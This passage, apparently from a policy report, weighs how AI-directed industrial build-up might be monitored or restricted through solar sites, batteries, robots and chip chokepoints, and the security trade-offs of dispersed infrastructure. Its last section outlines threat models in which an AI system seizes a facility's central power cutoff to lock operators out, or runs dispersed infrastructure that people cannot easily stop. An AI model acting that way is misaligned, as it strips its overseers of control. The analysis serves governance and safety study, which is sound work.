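Solar power also makes medium-sized sites easier to see. The panels for a 100-megawatt data centre would cover about 8 square kilometres, but a 100-kilowatt site needs only about 1,000 panels, which would fit on a warehouse roof.

Most metal production would stay in large, hot plants. DataCentreNews UK reports that the satellite company SatVu lists monitoring blast furnaces as a possible use for its thermal images. If low-temperature iron cells became affordable, some production could move to them and would be harder to spot. But controlling metals would do little to limit the early years of a build-up, because ten million humanoid robots at 80 kilograms each would weigh 0.8 million tonnes, while the world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, in many countries.

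Battery packs are easy to move and have many ordinary uses, so it would be hard to control who gets them. A solar-powered 100-megawatt site needs only as much battery capacity as the world demands in about eight hours at the 2026 rate. Controls would work better on the factories that make cells and electrode materials, most of which are in China. Even with such controls, a government would struggle to restrict supplies for AI-directed industry without also affecting carmakers.

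Carmakers in many countries could switch to making robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that gearboxes would be a chokepoint only for the first few years, so that chokepoint would weaken just as robots became numerous. Robots can also move after delivery, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. Cutting a robot's connection to a remote data centre would stop it from working properly unless it had enough computing power on board.

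Advanced chips are a chokepoint that no redesign now available would remove. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt production if necessary, because there are few chip factories, memory makers and lithography suppliers. They think a secret advanced-chip factory is infeasible for now, though cheaper lithography could eventually change that. A halt would leave millions of existing chips running for years. It would also do little to limit the supply of simpler chips for motors and inverters, because many older factories can make them.

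### Dispersal as protection

Large plants are also easier for the wrong people to seize or disable. Koopmanschap and Barten want to keep AI chips in monitored facilities, partly so that the operator can cut power to all of a facility's chips from one point. But an attacker could use the same point to shut the facility down, and an AI system that gained control of it could lock the operators out. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse central control over chips and the tracking of researchers, but they think uncontrolled AI development poses a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

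Ukraine's experience shows the value of dispersed power generation. In spring 2024, Russian attacks destroyed or damaged roughly 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, much of it in large power stations. Ukraine responded partly by installing small gas generators, solar panels and batteries, including at hospitals and water utilities. One successful strike can disable a 1,200-megawatt plant, but an attacker would have to disable 120 separate 5-megawatt generators to remove half that capacity. This advantage is much smaller if all the generators depend on one substation.

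Software can also undo the benefit of dispersal. Many inverters connect to their manufacturer over the internet, so somebody who controlled the manufacturer's servers might be able to switch off thousands at once without their owners' consent. Reuters reported in 2025 that somebody in China had remotely disabled solar inverters in the United States the previous November, during a commercial dispute between two suppliers.

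Kryś and colleagues list less concentrated power as a possible benefit of decentralised AI, and decentralised energy and manufacturing could have the same benefit. If thousands of households, towns and companies own solar panels and batteries that work without an internet connection, no government, company or AI system can easily turn them all off. But if a single AI system runs them all, having them spread out makes that system harder for people to stop.
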